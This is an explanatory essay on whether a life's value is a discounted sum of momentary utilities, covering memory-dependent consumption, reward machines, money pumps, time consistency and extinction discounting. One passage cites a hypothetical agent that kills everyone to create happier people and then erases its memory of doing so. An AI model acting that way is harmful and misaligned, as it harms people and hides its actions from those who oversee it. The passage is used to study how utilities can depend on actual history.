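Some economists treat good memories as one of the things people buy. In Minardi and Savochkin (2019), *Time for Memorable Consumption*, the value of a history of consumption is the discounted sum of the well-being in each period, which has two parts:

well-being at time t = u(cₜ) + M(everything consumed before t)

Here u(cₜ) is the utility of consuming cₜ, and M is the utility of remembering earlier consumption. M is negative for bad memories. One version of M follows the peak-end rule. In a simpler version, memories form a stock that fades over time and grows with new consumption.

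Minardi and Savochkin work out how a person with such a stock would spend and save. If income is certain, spending in each period is

c̄ + κ·(c̄ − m)

where c̄ is what the person would spend if memories did not matter, m is the stock of memories, and κ is a positive number that depends on the person's tastes. For example, suppose c̄ is 100 and κ is 0.2. A person with a stock of 90 spends 102 to build up more memories, while a person with a stock of 110 spends 98 and enjoys the memories they already have.

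The model may help explain why people's spending reacts more strongly to changes in income than standard theory predicts. With a discount factor of 0.95, a person in the standard version of this model spends 5 cents of an unexpected dollar straight away. If κ is 0.2, the person spends 6 cents.

Minardi and Savochkin describe a related model by Hai, Krueger and Postlewaite, in which an experience adds to memory only if it exceeds a level set by earlier ones. People in this model do better to save for an occasional spectacular holiday than to take an ordinary one every year, so their spending comes in bursts. Models in which people form habits usually predict that people will want to keep their spending smooth. Consistent with their own model, Hai and colleagues found that households spend differently on memorable goods than on durable goods or other goods that are quickly used up.

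People who value memories in this way violate separability for consumption, because what they buy this year affects how much they enjoy later years. But their well-being still adds up over time, so they are not evidence for holism. Minardi and Savochkin say that the model does not cover every way in which the past can matter. It leaves out, for example, a simple love of variety and a mother's wish to give today's treat to the child who did not get one yesterday. In the lobster experiment, the model can explain why the preferred date for the French dinner switches only if the lobster dinner changes how much people enjoy remembering the two meals after the five weeks. Until then, the lobster dinner adds the same amount to both options.

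## Whether the past can be written into the present state

Minardi and Savochkin's model can still use a sum because each period's well-being already includes the consumer's memories. Defenders of the reduction claim can answer most objections in a similar way, including the one about turning left once and right once, by adding whatever matters about the past to the description of the present. This gives an enriched state, such as "happily married to A after ten hard years with A" or "giving €100 to charity after promising it to a brother".

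### Wine, but not two days running

The wine drinker in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likes an occasional glass, but not on consecutive days. Suppose a glass is worth 2 after a day without wine and −1 after a day with wine, and a day without wine is worth 0. If the states are only "wine" and "no wine", these preferences are not separable. A glass on Wednesday adds 2 if there is no wine on Tuesday or Thursday, but subtracts 1 if there is wine on only one of those days. If that day is Thursday, Wednesday's glass is still worth 2, but it lowers the value of Thursday's glass from 2 to −1.

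In an exercise, the textbook suggests recording two things for each day: whether the person has wine, and whether they had wine the day before. This gives four possible daily states, and one utility function over them ranks every week correctly. A week with wine on days 2, 4 and 5 is worth 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. Moving the last glass to day 6 raises the total to 6.

The enriched states also remove the violation of stationarity. If we add a day with wine before a history that begins with wine, the original first day changes from "wine after a dry day" to "wine after wine". The result is not the original history delayed by a day, so stationarity does not require the person to rank it as before.

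The textbook treats a taste for steady pleasure in the same way. Someone who wants their pleasure to stay constant has a basic desire for this, in addition to their desires for pleasure on each day. If each day's state includes the previous day's pleasure, we can subtract something from a day's value whenever the pleasure has changed, and still add up the values of the days.

However, adding facts about the past to the state makes some sequences of states impossible. For example, a day with wine must be followed by a day whose state records wine the day before. Debreu's theorem therefore no longer applies, but the reinforcement learning theorems about lotteries can still justify a sum.

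We also risk counting the same thing twice. The textbook illustrates this with a choice between two flats. A list of pros and cons gives the central flat −2 and the suburban one 0. If we add separate points for the length of the commute and for how late the tenant can get up, the central flat gets 0 and the suburban one −2. But a shorter commute and later mornings were among the reasons a central location was good in the first place. Similarly, if today's state already includes a headache, subtracting a point for yesterday's wine may count the headache twice.

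We could instead record whether the person will have wine the next day, and give the low value to the first of two consecutive glasses. Without discounting, every week with a dry day before and after it would keep the same total. So the sum can fit the person's preferences without showing what any single evening is worth.

### Habits and reward machines

Economists use enriched states to model habits. In a simple version, a person's enjoyment of this year's spending depends on how far it exceeds half of last year's:

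enjoyment = √(spending this year − ½·spending last year)

Suppose the person can spend either 64 and then 68 over the next two years, or 100 and then 59. If they spent nothing last year, the first plan gives a value of 8 + 6 = 14 and the second gives 10 + 3 = 13. If they spent 128 last year, the first plan gives 0 + 6 = 6 and the second gives 6 + 3 = 9. The person's preference between the plans depends on past spending, so their preferences are not separable over spending. But if each year's state includes both this year's spending and last year's, a single function of the state gives the value of every year.

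A habit can also depend on all earlier spending without the state having to list that spending. If the habit is a weighted average that moves part of the way towards each year's spending, one number, the current habit level, is enough to summarize past spending.

Computer scientists have a similar device, the reward machine, which keeps track of the parts of the past that matter for a task. Suppose a robot should visit rooms A, B and C in that order, over and over. Its position does not show which room it should visit next. A reward machine can record this with three conditions, "A is next", "B is next" and "C is next". It moves to the following condition when the robot reaches the right room, and gives a reward of 1 for each completed round. If the robot can be in 25 places, there are 75 combinations of place and condition. The reward is Markov if we treat these combinations as the states.

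The timeless book example needs even less memory. Each year's state can record whether anyone reads the book that year and whether it went unread in any earlier year. We give −1 to the first year without a reader and 0 to every other year. Without discounting, a thousand-year history totals 0 if the author succeeds and −1 if the author fails.

Such short records work because many pasts make the same difference to the future. We can give two pasts the same enriched state if every continuation adds as much value after one as after the other. A designer may know which pasts to combine, but a program often has to learn this. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) point out in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* that deep reinforcement learning programs construct their own states, which may never satisfy the Markov assumption.

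### Traces of the past and facts about it

The present contains traces of the past, such as people's memories of promises and registries of land ownership, but these can disappear or mislead, so we may need to add information about the past to the state. For example, there may be no evidence that anyone read the timeless book in a particular year, and someone could forge a library record. A forged record would not satisfy the book's author, who wants people to have read it.

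A discussion of Stuart Armstrong's *Utility versus Reward function* includes the example of an agent that could kill everyone and replace them with happier people. The resulting world might be better than the present one if we ignore how it came about, but we think the change would be terrible. If the state records the killing only in the agent's memory, the agent could apparently remove the record by erasing its memory afterwards. One reply is that utility can depend on the actual history instead of the agent's memory of it.

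If the fundamental laws of physics are reversible, the exact state of the universe now determines every earlier state. But this helps the reduction claim very little. For the period utility to depend on whether Ann made a promise yesterday, it would have to depend on the positions of countless particles, and we would have to calculate their movements backwards. It is simpler to include the promise in the description of today's state. "Ann promised the money yesterday" is true today, but it is a fact about yesterday, so a state that includes it no longer describes only how things stand at one time.

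### Crediting each event with the change it makes

Taken to its limit, the enriched state includes everything that has happened so far. We can then write any utility function over finite histories as a sum, using the construction from Bowling and colleagues. Let hₜ be the history up to and including event t, and let the empty history h₀ have a utility of 0. The reward for event t is the change it makes to the utility of the history:

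rₜ = U(hₜ) − U(hₜ₋₁)

For a history of three events, the rewards add up to

[U(h₁) − U(h₀)] + [U(h₂) − U(h₁)] + [U(h₃) − U(h₂)] = U(h₃)

In the sum of the rewards, every intermediate utility appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the utility of the complete history remains. For example, if the utility is 4 after the first event, 1 after the second and 9 after the third, the rewards are 4, −3 and 8, which add up to 9.

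Writing the past into the present state works whatever the reason for a history's utility. If the later happiness of a marriage redeems its difficult early years, we can count the value of that redemption in the later years, when the state includes a record of both. A sum over states can therefore include any value that holists find in the relations between parts of a life.

If the agent only ranks complete histories, we can also choose the intermediate utilities however we like. If we set them all to 0, every event except the last gets a reward of 0, and the last gets a reward equal to the utility of the entire history. The result is technically a sum over time, but it doesn't divide the value between different times.

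Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to calculate such rewards, because doing so generally requires remembering the whole history.

Discounting makes the rewards larger, because the reward for an event t periods from now must be the change in utility divided by δᵗ. With a discount factor of 0.9, a change worth 1 needs a reward of about 194 if it comes in 50 periods, and about 37,600 if it comes in 100. The rewards therefore depend on the date, so the state must include the date as well as the past.

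Armstrong examines how far this equivalence extends. In his essay, rewards can depend on everything an agent has done and observed, and utilities belong to complete worlds, which include the agent's whole history. If the agent takes a fixed number of steps, every reward function has a utility function that leads to the same policies when maximized, and vice versa. Since the agent does not know how its history will continue, the reward for a step is the change in expected utility, assuming the agent follows a fixed default policy afterwards.

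Over an infinite future, the equivalence holds in only one direction if both functions must be bounded. Every discounted sum of bounded rewards gives a bounded utility function, but some bounded utility functions require unbounded rewards. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1/t² for choosing a certain action at time t. Its total utility cannot exceed about 1.64. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, however, the reward for choosing the action must be about 3.8 at time 100 and about 35,000 at time 200. Moving δ closer to 1 only delays this growth, because δᵗ eventually falls faster than 1/t² for any δ below 1.

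The construction can also fail completely if we choose the wrong default policy. Armstrong's example is an agent that gets a utility of 1 if it always chooses one action and 0 if it ever chooses another. Suppose the default policy is to choose one of the other actions. Whatever the agent has done so far, its expected utility under this policy is 0, so every reward is 0. The rewards then give the agent no reason to choose the right action.

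Some preferences over endless histories can't be expressed as a convergent sum of rewards. Suppose someone cares only about whether they visit the sea infinitely often, and that the rewards add up to 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. Let the person stay away until the running total falls below 1/4, which must happen because never visiting again would lead to a total of 0. They then visit every day until the total is above 3/4, stay away until it is below 1/4 again, and repeat this forever. This person visits the sea infinitely often, but the running total never settles on 1, so no such rewards exist. Armstrong's general result therefore assumes that the distant future's influence on utility shrinks to zero.

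### What memory costs

Adding one yes-or-no fact about the past to the state doubles the number of possible states. Recording whether there was wine on each of the past T days multiplies the number by 2ᵀ, which is more than a billion for 30 days.

If each state includes the whole past, the formula is no shorter than the list of utilities it replaces. In the example with ten states and ten periods, that list had ten billion entries. The formula needs a period utility for each of the 10 possible states in the first period, the 100 in the second, and so on up to the ten billion in the last, which is more than 11 billion numbers in total.

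Some preferences need more memory than any finite number of conditions can provide. Suppose a borrower takes out and repays loans of equal size, and an agent gives a finite history a utility of 1 if the borrower has repaid every loan by the end, and 0 otherwise. If the memory has only ten conditions, at least two debts of between one and eleven loans must lead to the same condition, say debts of three and five loans. Three repayments would then add the same value to an undiscounted sum in both cases, but they should add 1 if the borrower owes three loans and 0 if the borrower owes five. The same argument applies to any finite number of conditions, so the state needs a counter with no upper limit.

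The more serious objection is that if the state can include the whole past, the reduction claim fits every utility function over finite histories, so we learn nothing from it about anyone's preferences. For example, someone who prefers a life that gets better over time to one that gets worse can accept the claim and keep that preference.

When each state includes a full record of the past, the conditions behind the formula also no longer rule out any preferences. To test separability, we need histories that differ on Monday and are the same on Tuesday, but this is impossible if Tuesday's state records what happened on Monday. To test stationarity, we need to delay a state without changing it, but adding a day before the state changes its record of the past. And since no state can occur twice in a history, it means little to say that a state has the same value whenever it occurs.

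The practical benefits disappear too. The Bellman equation still holds, but the agent has to calculate a separate value for every possible past. It never returns to the same state, so it can't reuse what it learned there.

### Money pumps

A similar dispute concerns arguments for the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. The best-known argument is the money pump. Suppose someone prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay $1 for each improvement. Starting with A and $10, they trade for B, then C, then A again, and end up with A and $7. Such arguments, often called coherence arguments, are supposed to show that an agent should have a utility function.

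*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) discusses the argument that, because of coherence theorems, advanced AI systems will tend to pursue goals consistently. Rohin Shah objected that the theorems allow utilities over whole histories. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarizes his objection as the point that, whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that rates the exact history it produces above every other. Even a robot that only twitches could be maximizing a utility function that rates the history with exactly those twitches highest.

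Grace, writing for AI Impacts, compares this to an airline boasting that it has money-pumped its passengers. Like Ngo's traveller, the passengers may want a round trip. The twitching robot might likewise care about whole histories instead of adding up successes at separate moments.

Grace replies that coherence depends on the preferences an agent actually has, not on those an observer can invent for it. This seems right if an agent's preferences are more than a summary of its behavior. If the robot doesn't care about twitching, we can't defend its choices by pointing out that another robot might. But the reply gives us no reason to think that the agent's actual preferences are about states. We would have to learn that from how it was built or trained, or from its choices in various situations.

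In *a confusion about preference orderings*, the blogger nostalgebraist assumes that the state includes everything the agent cares about. If A, B and C are complete states, going from A through B and C back to A can't be a loss, because the agent ends in exactly the state it started in. For the trades to be harmful, the states must include money, so the agent starts in "A with $10" and ends in "A with $7". These are different states, so the trades don't form a cycle, and an agent that can plan ahead will foresee the outcome and refuse at least one of them.

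An agent that judges each trade only by whether it looks like an improvement, without planning, can fail even if its preferences are ordinary. Suppose it likes C best and B least, and can get from A to C only by going through B. If it always refuses to move to a worse state, it will stay at A forever. If the agent in the money pump trades this way, it loses money because it fails to plan, not because its preferences are circular.

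Several commenters disagreed, arguing that planning protects an agent only if it knows what is coming. Suppose a diner has circular preferences among three pizzas, and a waiter offers to change the order for $1. If the diner knows there will be exactly five offers, they can refuse the first four and pay once. But suppose the waiter rolls a die after each change and makes another offer only on a six. Each offer is then probably the last, so the diner has a reason to accept it, and will keep paying as long as the sixes continue.

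Another commenter argued that the objects of preference should be whole histories. Nostalgebraist objected that preferences over complete histories would have almost no rational constraints, and that famous arguments about sequences of choices would make no sense. Nostalgebraist added that nobody chooses between complete descriptions of the rest of their life and that, if nostalgebraist had to, the only practical method would be to combine preferences about the separate events. This gives some support to the reduction claim as a description of how people think, although people could combine preferences without adding them up.

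The commenter answered that we can have preferences over histories and still ignore most of the differences between them. Suppose someone prefers red shirts on weekdays and green ones at weekends, and pays $1 to swap them every Saturday and Monday. This person's preferences change with the day, but they are not circular, and the money buys something the person wants. Now suppose that for next Monday the same person prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. They exchange a ticket for a red shirt for a yellow one, exchange that for a green one, and then pay $1 to get the red one back. They have lost $1 and will wear the same shirt on Monday as they would have without trading.

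The money pump works here even though the preferences are about histories. It requires only that the person doesn't care, for its own sake, which tickets they traded along the way. If they enjoyed the trading, we could say the dollar paid for the enjoyment. So the argument depends on which differences between histories matter to the person.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* avoids the problem by considering agents that care only about the state at a fixed final time. (A nontrivial theorem must exclude the case where all final states have the same value, because any behavior would then be optimal.) Suppose a building has a front door and a side door that lead to the same hall, with two prize rooms beyond it. An agent that cares only about which room it ends up in can't strictly prefer one room after entering by the front door and the other after entering by the side door. If the final state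 also records which door the agent used, the agent can have both preferences.

### Which differences count

To keep such arguments from becoming empty, we need a rule for when two outcomes count as different. In *Weighing Goods*, Broome proposed distinguishing outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. His preferences look circular, but Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is different from staying at home after turning down the mountains. Under Broome's rule, this reply succeeds only if it is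 rational to care about the difference.

Under the rule, we can include the wine we drank yesterday in today's state, since it is reasonable to want variety. We can also include promises if it is reasonable to care about keeping them. But we can't treat two histories as different outcomes because a robot twitched at 3.01 in one and 3.02 in the other, unless there is a reason to care about the timing.

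But someone who applies the rule must first decide which preferences are rational, so it can't settle the dispute between hedonists and holists. A hedonist may say that ten hard years with A give us no reason to prefer later happiness with A, apart from any effect on how the couple feel, but Velleman thinks they do. Someone who thinks no preference is irrational will allow every distinction, which makes the reduction claim empty again. For the descriptive version of the claim, the rule is too strict, because people may care about differences they have no good reason to care about. It would be better for that version to include whatever the person cares about, provided we have evidence of this apart from the choice we are trying to explain.

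### A reduction that could fail

The reduction claim has content only if someone's preferences could conflict with it. We can ensure this by deciding what the state will record before we look at the preferences we want to explain. Different pasts must sometimes lead to the same enriched state, and we can then check whether each continuation adds the same value whichever of those pasts came before it. We should also be able to estimate the period utility from some histories and use it to predict how the person ranks others.

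The account of the wine drinker passes this test. A week has 128 possible patterns of days with and without wine. If we set the value of a dry day at 0 and a glass after a dry day at 1, we only need to measure the value of a glass after a day with wine. We can then predict the ranking of all 128 weeks from that one number, assuming no discounting and a dry day before the week begins.

This prediction could easily be wrong. If the person prefers a week with wine on days 1, 3 and 5 to one with wine on days 1, 3, 5 and 7, it is not enough for each state to record only the previous day. We could add the number of glasses so far that week, and the claim would still rule out some preferences. But if we keep adding facts until each state records every earlier day of the week, we have 254 states to explain the ranking of 128 weeks, and no ranking could refute the claim.

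The amount of memory required is therefore a better measure of the disagreement than a yes or no answer. The example of a thousand years of readers requires one remembered fact, and Velleman's marriages may require only a few. But if any event in a life could change the meaning of any other, no summary much shorter than the life would be enough. Loewenstein and Prelec's experiments count against a sum over the weekends as the experiments described them, but don't show how much memory a sum would need to fit people's ratings.

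An economist or a programmer may accept a sum over states that include a few facts about the past, because it makes preferences easier to measure and plans easier to calculate. A hedonist can't accept it so easily, because if happiness with A is worth more after hard years with A, two moments that feel exactly the same can have different values.

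## Whether later times count for less, and at a constant rate

People who agree that the value of a history is a weighted sum over its states can still disagree about the weights. Some dispute whether the discount factor must be constant over time, which depends largely on whether people should be able to keep to their plans. Others dispute whether a state should count for less just because it comes later. Both disputes are harder to settle if the history never ends.

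### Ten today or eleven tomorrow

The person who gives pleasure a weight of 1 today and 0.5 on each of the next two days violates stationarity, but this causes trouble only if they apply the same weights each day, starting from the current day. On Monday, ten units on Tuesday are worth 5 and eleven on Wednesday are worth 5.5, so the person plans to wait. On Tuesday, the ten units are worth 10 and the eleven are still worth 5.5, so the person takes the ten, although they have learned nothing new.

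This can leave the person worse off. On Monday, they would sacrifice up to half a unit of pleasure to lock in the plan, and on Tuesday they would sacrifice up to 4.5 units to undo the lock. If they do both, they get the ten units they would have had anyway, minus what they sacrificed.

In the 1950s, the economist Robert Strotz argued that people avoid such reversals only if they discount at a constant rate. Let D(k) be the weight of a state k periods away, with D(0) = 1. Today, the weight of period t + 1 relative to period t is D(t + 1)/D(t). When period t arrives, it is D(1)/D(0), which is just D(1). If the person is to agree with their earlier self about every such trade-off, then for every t

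D(t + 1)/D(t) = D(1)

So D(t) = δ^t, where δ = D(1) is the discount factor. We already derived constant discounting from stationarity, but Strotz's argument also gives a reason to want it.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that many real preference reversals have little to do with how people discount later times. Cravings affect our choices about today's lunch more than our choices about tomorrow's, so we plan to have salad and then order fries. On this explanation, people change their plans because what they want has changed.

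### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Strotz's argument assumes that the weights depend only on how far away a state is. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, makes this assumption explicit by distinguishing three properties of preferences about dated payments:

- Stationarity: at any one time, the ranking of two payments depends on their sizes and the gap between them, but not on how far away they both are.
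- Time invariance: the person ranks payments the same way at different times if the delays, counted from the time of ranking, are the same.
- Time consistency: the person ranks two payments on fixed calendar dates the same way whenever they consider them.

Any two of time invariance, time consistency and stationarity imply the third. Suppose someone with time-invariant and time-consistent preferences is indifferent between $100 now and $105 in a week. By time invariance, they will be indifferent in four weeks between $100 then and $105 a week later. By time consistency, they must already be indifferent between $100 in four weeks and $105 in five, as stationarity requires. Halevy proves the other two cases by similar steps.

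Preferences can have just one of the three properties. The person who takes ten units on Tuesday has time-invariant preferences that are neither stationary nor time-consistent. Someone who gives Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday fixed weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 has preferences that are only time-consistent. On Tuesday they still count Tuesday and Wednesday equally, so they stick to Monday's plan. Someone who discounts by 0.9 a year until they turn forty and by 0.8 afterwards has stationary preferences at every age, but they change their mind at forty, so their preferences are neither time-invariant nor time-consistent.

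Time consistency therefore requires a constant discount factor only if preferences are also time-invariant, and it is hard to defend time invariance as a requirement of rationality. A parent might sensibly give extra weight to the years when their children are at home, whatever year it is now.

Schwarz adds in *Time consistency and stationarity* that time invariance can fail even if a person's basic tastes never change. Suppose the wine drinker had no wine yesterday and knows that they will have some in nine days. They want wine today but not in ten days, which violates stationarity. But their future self won't want wine on that day either, so the two don't disagree. Time invariance fails because having wine after a day without it is different from having it two days in a row.

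Halevy writes that he does not assume separability. Schwarz replies that ranking a payment at one date against a payment at another, without specifying what comes before or after, assumes that the rest doesn't matter. Schwarz seems right, although the assumption is mild for a single payment of $10 or $100. Strotz's argument likewise starts from a sum, so we can use it to learn about the weights in a sum but not to show that value adds up over time.

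### How people choose as time passes

In most experiments on discounting, people answer all the questions on one day. This tests stationarity, but doesn't directly test whether people will change their minds. Halevy therefore questioned first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia twice, four weeks apart. They chose between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 paid a week later, and made similar choices with a tenth of the money. In the first session, the earlier payment was either immediate or four weeks away. In the second session, it was immediate.

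The smallest later payment that a student would wait for could thus be compared across three situations. Comparing the two answers given at the start tests stationarity, comparing the two about weeks four and five tests time consistency, and comparing the two about an immediate payment tests time invariance.

Halevy's main analysis covers 117 students. Each knew that a coin toss would decide whether their earlier or later choice about weeks four and five counted, so they might have answered consistently just to reduce risk. The results were similar in a version with a five-week gap, where only the later choice counted and another 59 students did not know beforehand that they would face the same choices again.

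At least half of the students were time-consistent, and three-quarters of these made stationary choices. About half of the students who were not time-consistent also made stationary choices. If we take these fractions as exact, three-eighths of the students had all three properties, and a quarter made stationary choices but changed their minds later. People usually explain such reversals by present bias, an extra preference for whatever is immediate, but present bias makes choices non-stationary. It could therefore explain the reversals of at most another quarter of the students, those who were neither time-consistent nor stationary.

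Halevy suggests that some students' need for cash changed in ways they had not foreseen. Others may have thought a future payment was less certain than money in hand. The size of the steps also suggests that the experiment measured more than how students discount their well-being. A student who needs $101 next week to give up $100 today is asking for interest of about 68 per cent a year.

Some later experiments, called convex time budget experiments, let people divide money between two dates instead of choosing one. *How Soon Is Now?* reports evidence of present bias from experiments of this kind. Because people can save money, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, also asked people to schedule tedious tasks. They found little time inconsistency in choices about money but considerably more in choices about work. People with more present bias about work were more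 likely to want a way to commit to their plans.

A single constant discount factor therefore doesn't describe everyone, especially in choices about effort. This is weaker evidence against the claim that rational people discount at a constant rate, because someone who wants to be held to a plan seems to regard their own present bias as a mistake.

### Groups and mixed motives

A group can discount at a varying rate even if each member discounts at a constant one. Suppose two people share everything and have an equal say, but one has a yearly discount factor of 0.5 and the other 0.9. If they average their weights, next year counts for 0.7 as much as this year, and the year after for (0.25 + 0.81)/2 = 0.53. The weight is multiplied by 0.7 over the first year of delay and by about 0.76 over the second. This yearly factor keeps rising towards 0.9, because the impatient person soon gives later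 years almost no weight.

The couple would rather have 10 units of well-being now than 14 next year, because the 14 are worth only 14·0.7 = 9.8 to them now. If both options are delayed by a year, they plan to wait for the 14, which are now worth about 7.4, while the 10 are worth 7. But once that year has passed, they average their weights again and take the 10. Neither would change their mind alone, because the patient one always prefers to wait and the impatient one always prefers the 10.

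Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove a general result about people who discount a shared stream of consumption at different rates. Any method of combining their utilities is time-inconsistent if it is Pareto efficient and does not simply follow one member. (A method is Pareto efficient if it never selects an option when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody.)

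The couple can keep to their first plan if they give the patient person's preferences more weight each year. After one year, they must weight their current preferences in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, which gives the patient person 64 per cent of the weight, and after two years 76 per cent. The group is then time-consistent but not time-invariant, and the impatient person eventually has almost no influence.

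Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes the same problem within a single agent that values both play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
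| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same four values, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no fixed way of combining such objectives avoids the problem. Suppose the combined preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and rank two options equally whenever their values are equal on every objective. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values. Delaying everything by a step multiplies differences in the value of play by 0.5 and differences in the value of work by 0.9. Dynamic consistency requires a single multiplier for the combined value, which cannot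 equal both 0.5 and 0.9.

The solution is again to let the weights depend on the past. After one step, the weight on play becomes 0.5 and the weight on work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9·3 = 2.70, while playing once more before working is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts working. The enriched state needs only one extra number for each objective.

But this gives the agent's first-day preferences control over everything it does. If those preferences later change, it is unclear why the old ones should prevail. Pitis proposes a compromise in which the influence of earlier preferences gradually fades. In one example, the agent develops a taste for occasional play. With slow fading, it plays once, works for 50 days, and then plays every tenth day. This plan is worth 3.198 by the agent's first-day preferences, almost as much as the maximum of 3.200.

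A changing discount rate can also be consistent if it comes from uncertainty about risk. Suppose a company owes someone a payment every year it survives. The company is equally likely to be sound, with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, or shaky, with a 50 per cent chance. The chance of receiving the payment is 70 per cent after one year and 53 per cent after two, the same weights as the couple's. If the company survives the first year, the probability that it is sound rises from 50 to 64 per cent. A person who updates on this evidence will trade off the later payments as they planned to. Halevy mentions perceived risk of this kind as one reason preferences can be time-consistent but not stationary.

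### Whether to discount at all

In the 1928 paper that founded the economic theory of optimal saving, Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. Sidgwick had already argued that, from a universal point of view, the time at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) collect these and similar remarks in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*. They also point out that if we discount well-being at 2 per cent a year, a life that begins in 35 years counts for half as much as an otherwise identical life that begins now.

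Discounting well-being is different from discounting goods. Economists often write the discount rate for consumption as

r = ρ + θ·g

Here ρ is the discount rate for utility, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and θ is 2, then r is 4 per cent even when ρ is 0. Ramsey could accept this rate, because it gives future goods less weight only when their owners will need them less. If climate change made people poorer by 1 per cent a year, then with the same ρ and θ, r would be −2 per cent, and future goods would count for more than present ones.

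The economist Kenneth Arrow defended a positive ρ by arguing that impartiality demands too much of people alive now. Suppose each unit of consumption that the first generation gives up provides every later generation with a small amount α. If period utility is proportional to consumption and nobody discounts, then for any positive α it is best for the first generation to give up everything. Arrow thought no generation could be morally required to save that much.

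However, discounting is an unreliable way to limit the sacrifice. With a discount factor of 0.98, the later benefits of sacrificing one unit are worth 49·α, so the formula still requires the first generation to give up everything if α is more than about 2 per cent. Arrow's complaint may be about what morality can require of people. Someone can agree that the history with the great sacrifice is better and still deny that anyone has a duty to bring it about. Assuming that extra consumption matters less to richer people also reduces the required sacrifice, and Ramsey found that an optimal saving plan could exist without discounting.

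Impatience is easier to defend when it concerns only one's own life. If someone cares more about the next year than about the one after, the formula with δ below 1 describes their preferences correctly, and they are not obviously making an error. Chichilnisky and colleagues do not see why such impatience should matter to ethics, since it gives us no reason to favour people born earlier over people born later. Koopmans began with the impatience of an individual consumer.

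### Discounting for the chance of extinction

Chichilnisky and colleagues take a middle position. They give equal weight to everyone's well-being, but multiply each generation's well-being by the probability that humanity survives long enough for that generation to exist. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent each year, a life that begins in 35 years counts about 97 per cent as much as one that begins now, and a life that begins in a century about 90 per cent as much.

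Chichilnisky and colleagues derive this from a thought experiment about an impartial person who might turn out to be anyone. With a finite population, this person has an equal chance of being each individual, so they care about everyone equally. Equal chances are impossible with infinitely many individuals, because they would add up to zero or infinity. Chichilnisky and colleagues instead make the chances equal on the condition that the individual's generation comes into existence.

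These chances add up to 1 only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year and a constant number of births, the expected total is about 1,000 years' worth of births. If births grew by 0.2 per cent a year forever, the expected total would be infinite and the method would fail. The method also requires upper and lower limits on how good or bad a life can be.

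On this view, the discount factor comes from the probability of extinction rather than from preferences, so two histories that are certain to last equally long should be compared without discounting. The factor is constant only if the risk of extinction is constant, and it does not determine how a patient person should compare two histories that never end. The choice of zero point for utility also matters more than usual, because the value of a person's life is compared with not existing, to which Chichilnisky and colleagues assign a utility of 0.

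They consider only risks that people cannot affect, such as supervolcanoes. If people can reduce the risk, extinction discounting gives them a strong reason to do so. Cutting a constant yearly risk from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent doubles the expected number of future years from 500 to 1,000. The discount factor then depends on what people do, which goes beyond the reduction claim's single fixed δ. (Reinforcement learning has a general version of this in its transition-dependent discounting.)

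### What endless histories rule out

Without discounting, an endless run of good states has an infinite total, and so does an endless run of states that are twice as good. Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, gives an example with infinitely many babies, each with a utility of 2. Stealing candy from one of them lowers its utility to 1. The total is infinite with or without the theft, so we can't explain what is wrong with the theft by comparing totals.

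One might hope to find a better way of giving each endless history a number. It would be natural to want three things from it:

- Impartiality: swapping the states at two times makes no difference.
- Sensitivity: improving the state at one time, and making none worse, makes the history better.
- Continuity: small changes to a history make only small differences to its utility.

Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that these conditions conflict, though *Sustainable recursive social welfare functions* (Asheim, Mitra and Tungodden 2009) credits the result to both Diamond and Menahem Yaari. The conflict is easiest to see if we count two histories as close when they agree over a long initial stretch. Suppose a history has one good period, followed by bad periods forever. By impartiality, moving the good period to the hundredth or millionth place makes no difference. But the later the good period comes,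 the closer the history is to one that is always bad. By continuity, one good period must therefore be worth nothing, which contradicts sensitivity. The theorem also holds with Koopmans's weaker continuity condition, which counts histories as close only if they nearly agree in every period.

Giving up continuity would not help, because Basu and Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical utility function, continuous or not, is both impartial and sensitive. This holds even when the world has only two possible states, one good and one bad, and the proof for that case is short.

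We can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in a sequence, one for each period. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the history that is good in exactly the periods whose fraction is below r. Let y(r) be the same history with one bad period made good. By sensitivity, y(r) has a higher utility than x(r), which leaves a gap between the two utilities.

Now take a number s larger than r. The history x(s) is good whenever x(r) is, and also in infinitely many other periods. By impartiality, we can move the extra good period in y(r) to one of these without changing the history's utility. Then x(s) is good whenever the rearranged history is, and in further periods too, so x(s) has a higher utility than y(r). The gap for s therefore lies entirely above the gap for r, and each real number between 0 and 1 has a separate gap. Each gap contains a fraction, so we would need a different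 fraction for each of these real numbers. That is impossible, because we can list the fractions but not the real numbers. So no such utility function exists.

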